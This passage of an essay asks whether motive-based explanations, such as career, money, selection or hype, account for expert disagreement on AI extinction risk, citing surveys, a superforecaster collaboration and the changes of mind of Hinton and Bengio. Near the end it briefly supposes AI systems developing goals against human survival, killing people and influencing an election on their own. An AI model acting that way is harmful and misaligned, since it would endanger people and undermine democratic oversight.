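Much as Caplan did with economists, we can look for people who lack a suspected cause and see whether they hold the view anyway.

| Suspected cause | People who lack it | Their estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics haven't studied the arguments | Sceptics at the end of the collaboration | median 0.12% |
| Sceptics have careers or money in AI | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | median 0.38% |
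| Worried people chose to work on AI safety, depend on its funders or talk mainly to one another | Authors at AI conferences, surveyed in 2023 | median 5%, with at least 38% of them giving 10% or more |
| Worried people are selling AI | Geoffrey Hinton in December 2024, after leaving Google | 10 to 20% |

None of the suspected causes seems necessary for holding the view it is meant to explain. Superforecasters mostly have no career in AI to protect, yet in the tournament they were more sceptical than the AI experts, whose median was 3 percent. Many AI researchers who don't work on safety put the risk high enough to take seriously. The comparison is rough, because these estimates are for slightly different events and periods, and a few people in each group may have the suspected cause after all.

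These causes might still push people further in a direction they already favour. The concerned group's 20 percent is four times the typical AI researcher's figure, and selection or isolation could explain some of the gap. Careers in AI could also make some researchers less worried. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as we would expect if they had a financial motive to do so. But they were also slightly less likely to think that people can always turn AI systems off. The survey included too few people from industry for either difference to mean much.

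Money is an especially weak explanation because both sides use it. A company's researchers are said to be protecting their product if they play down the danger, and advertising its power or trying to burden competitors if they warn of it. An observer who accepts both explanations can attribute anything a company says to greed. Either could be true of a particular statement, but anyone who offers one has to say in advance which statements it predicts. The hype explanation predicts that companies and enthusiasts will exaggerate what AI can do. They may have done so in many advertisements, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's performance on the four AI benchmarks.

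Anthropic's redactions are ambiguous in the same way. The company said it was removing information that could help its competitors. A company with an impressive secret would do this, but so might a company that wanted to present an impressive conclusion without anyone checking the details.

Yudkowsky's theory that researchers hide their unease from one another fits the evidence a little better. It predicts that people will become more willing to speak in public even if their private opinions stay much the same. The median estimate in the large anonymous surveys didn't change between 2016 and 2023, while public warnings from leading researchers became far more common. But this doesn't tell us whether that estimate is too low.

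### What changes of mind add

Hinton is useful evidence because most explanations of why worried people are mistaken don't fit him. He didn't enter AI to study its dangers, and he left Google before speaking freely. His reputation rests on the methods he now warns about, which gives him a reason to defend them.

Hinton has also explained what changed his mind. For years he had tried to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed that brains learned better. In 2023 he said that large language models had persuaded him that digital systems might learn better. They know far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and many copies of a model can learn different things and share them almost instantly. These reasons concern the systems themselves, so Hinton could disagree with his colleagues, and with his earlier self, without first working out what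 had misled them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of the risk at about 50 percent, well above the 10 to 20 percent that Hinton has given. The two figures seem to measure different things. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that he gave a lower number because other people he respected thought it was smaller. Lewis draws the same distinction, between how the arguments look to someone and what they believe all things considered.

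Bengio's change of mind is weaker evidence than a second independent opinion would be, because he and Hinton have worked closely for decades and were reacting to the same systems. LeCun saw those systems too and remained unworried. The news also reports famous conversions but not the people who consider an argument and keep their view. In the collaboration, where the researchers recorded every forecast, ten participants became less worried and about five became more worried.

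Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds mainly about how fast AI was advancing, and later measurements have supported them. Hinton was already pessimistic about the consequences, so his change of mind is good evidence that specialists could badly misjudge the pace, but weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Do the error theories do any work?

On the pace of progress, someone who knows that forecasters have expected AI's advances too late can move their own dates earlier without knowing why the forecasters were wrong. An explanation would help mainly in predicting whether the bias will continue. If researchers were timid because earlier booms had embarrassed the field, the bias should fade now that bold forecasts are respectable. If people tend to underestimate anything that grows exponentially, it should last as long as the growth does. Lifland and colleagues were hardly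 timid but were still surprised, which slightly favours the second explanation.

There is no record to correct for the danger itself. The error theories give an outsider some reason to put less weight on how many researchers are unworried and how many safety researchers are alarmed, but no reason to think the risk is high or low. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines debates about AI on a popular podcast and traces the disagreement over existential risk to different premises about the question itself. Participants in the collaboration likewise disagreed about how likely an AI system is to develop goals that conflict with human survival, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger.

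The sceptics also said which events would worry them more. If AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. If an AI influenced a democratic election on its own, the forecast would rise to 1.5 percent. Participants made forecasts on more than thirty such questions, none of them about the other side's motives.
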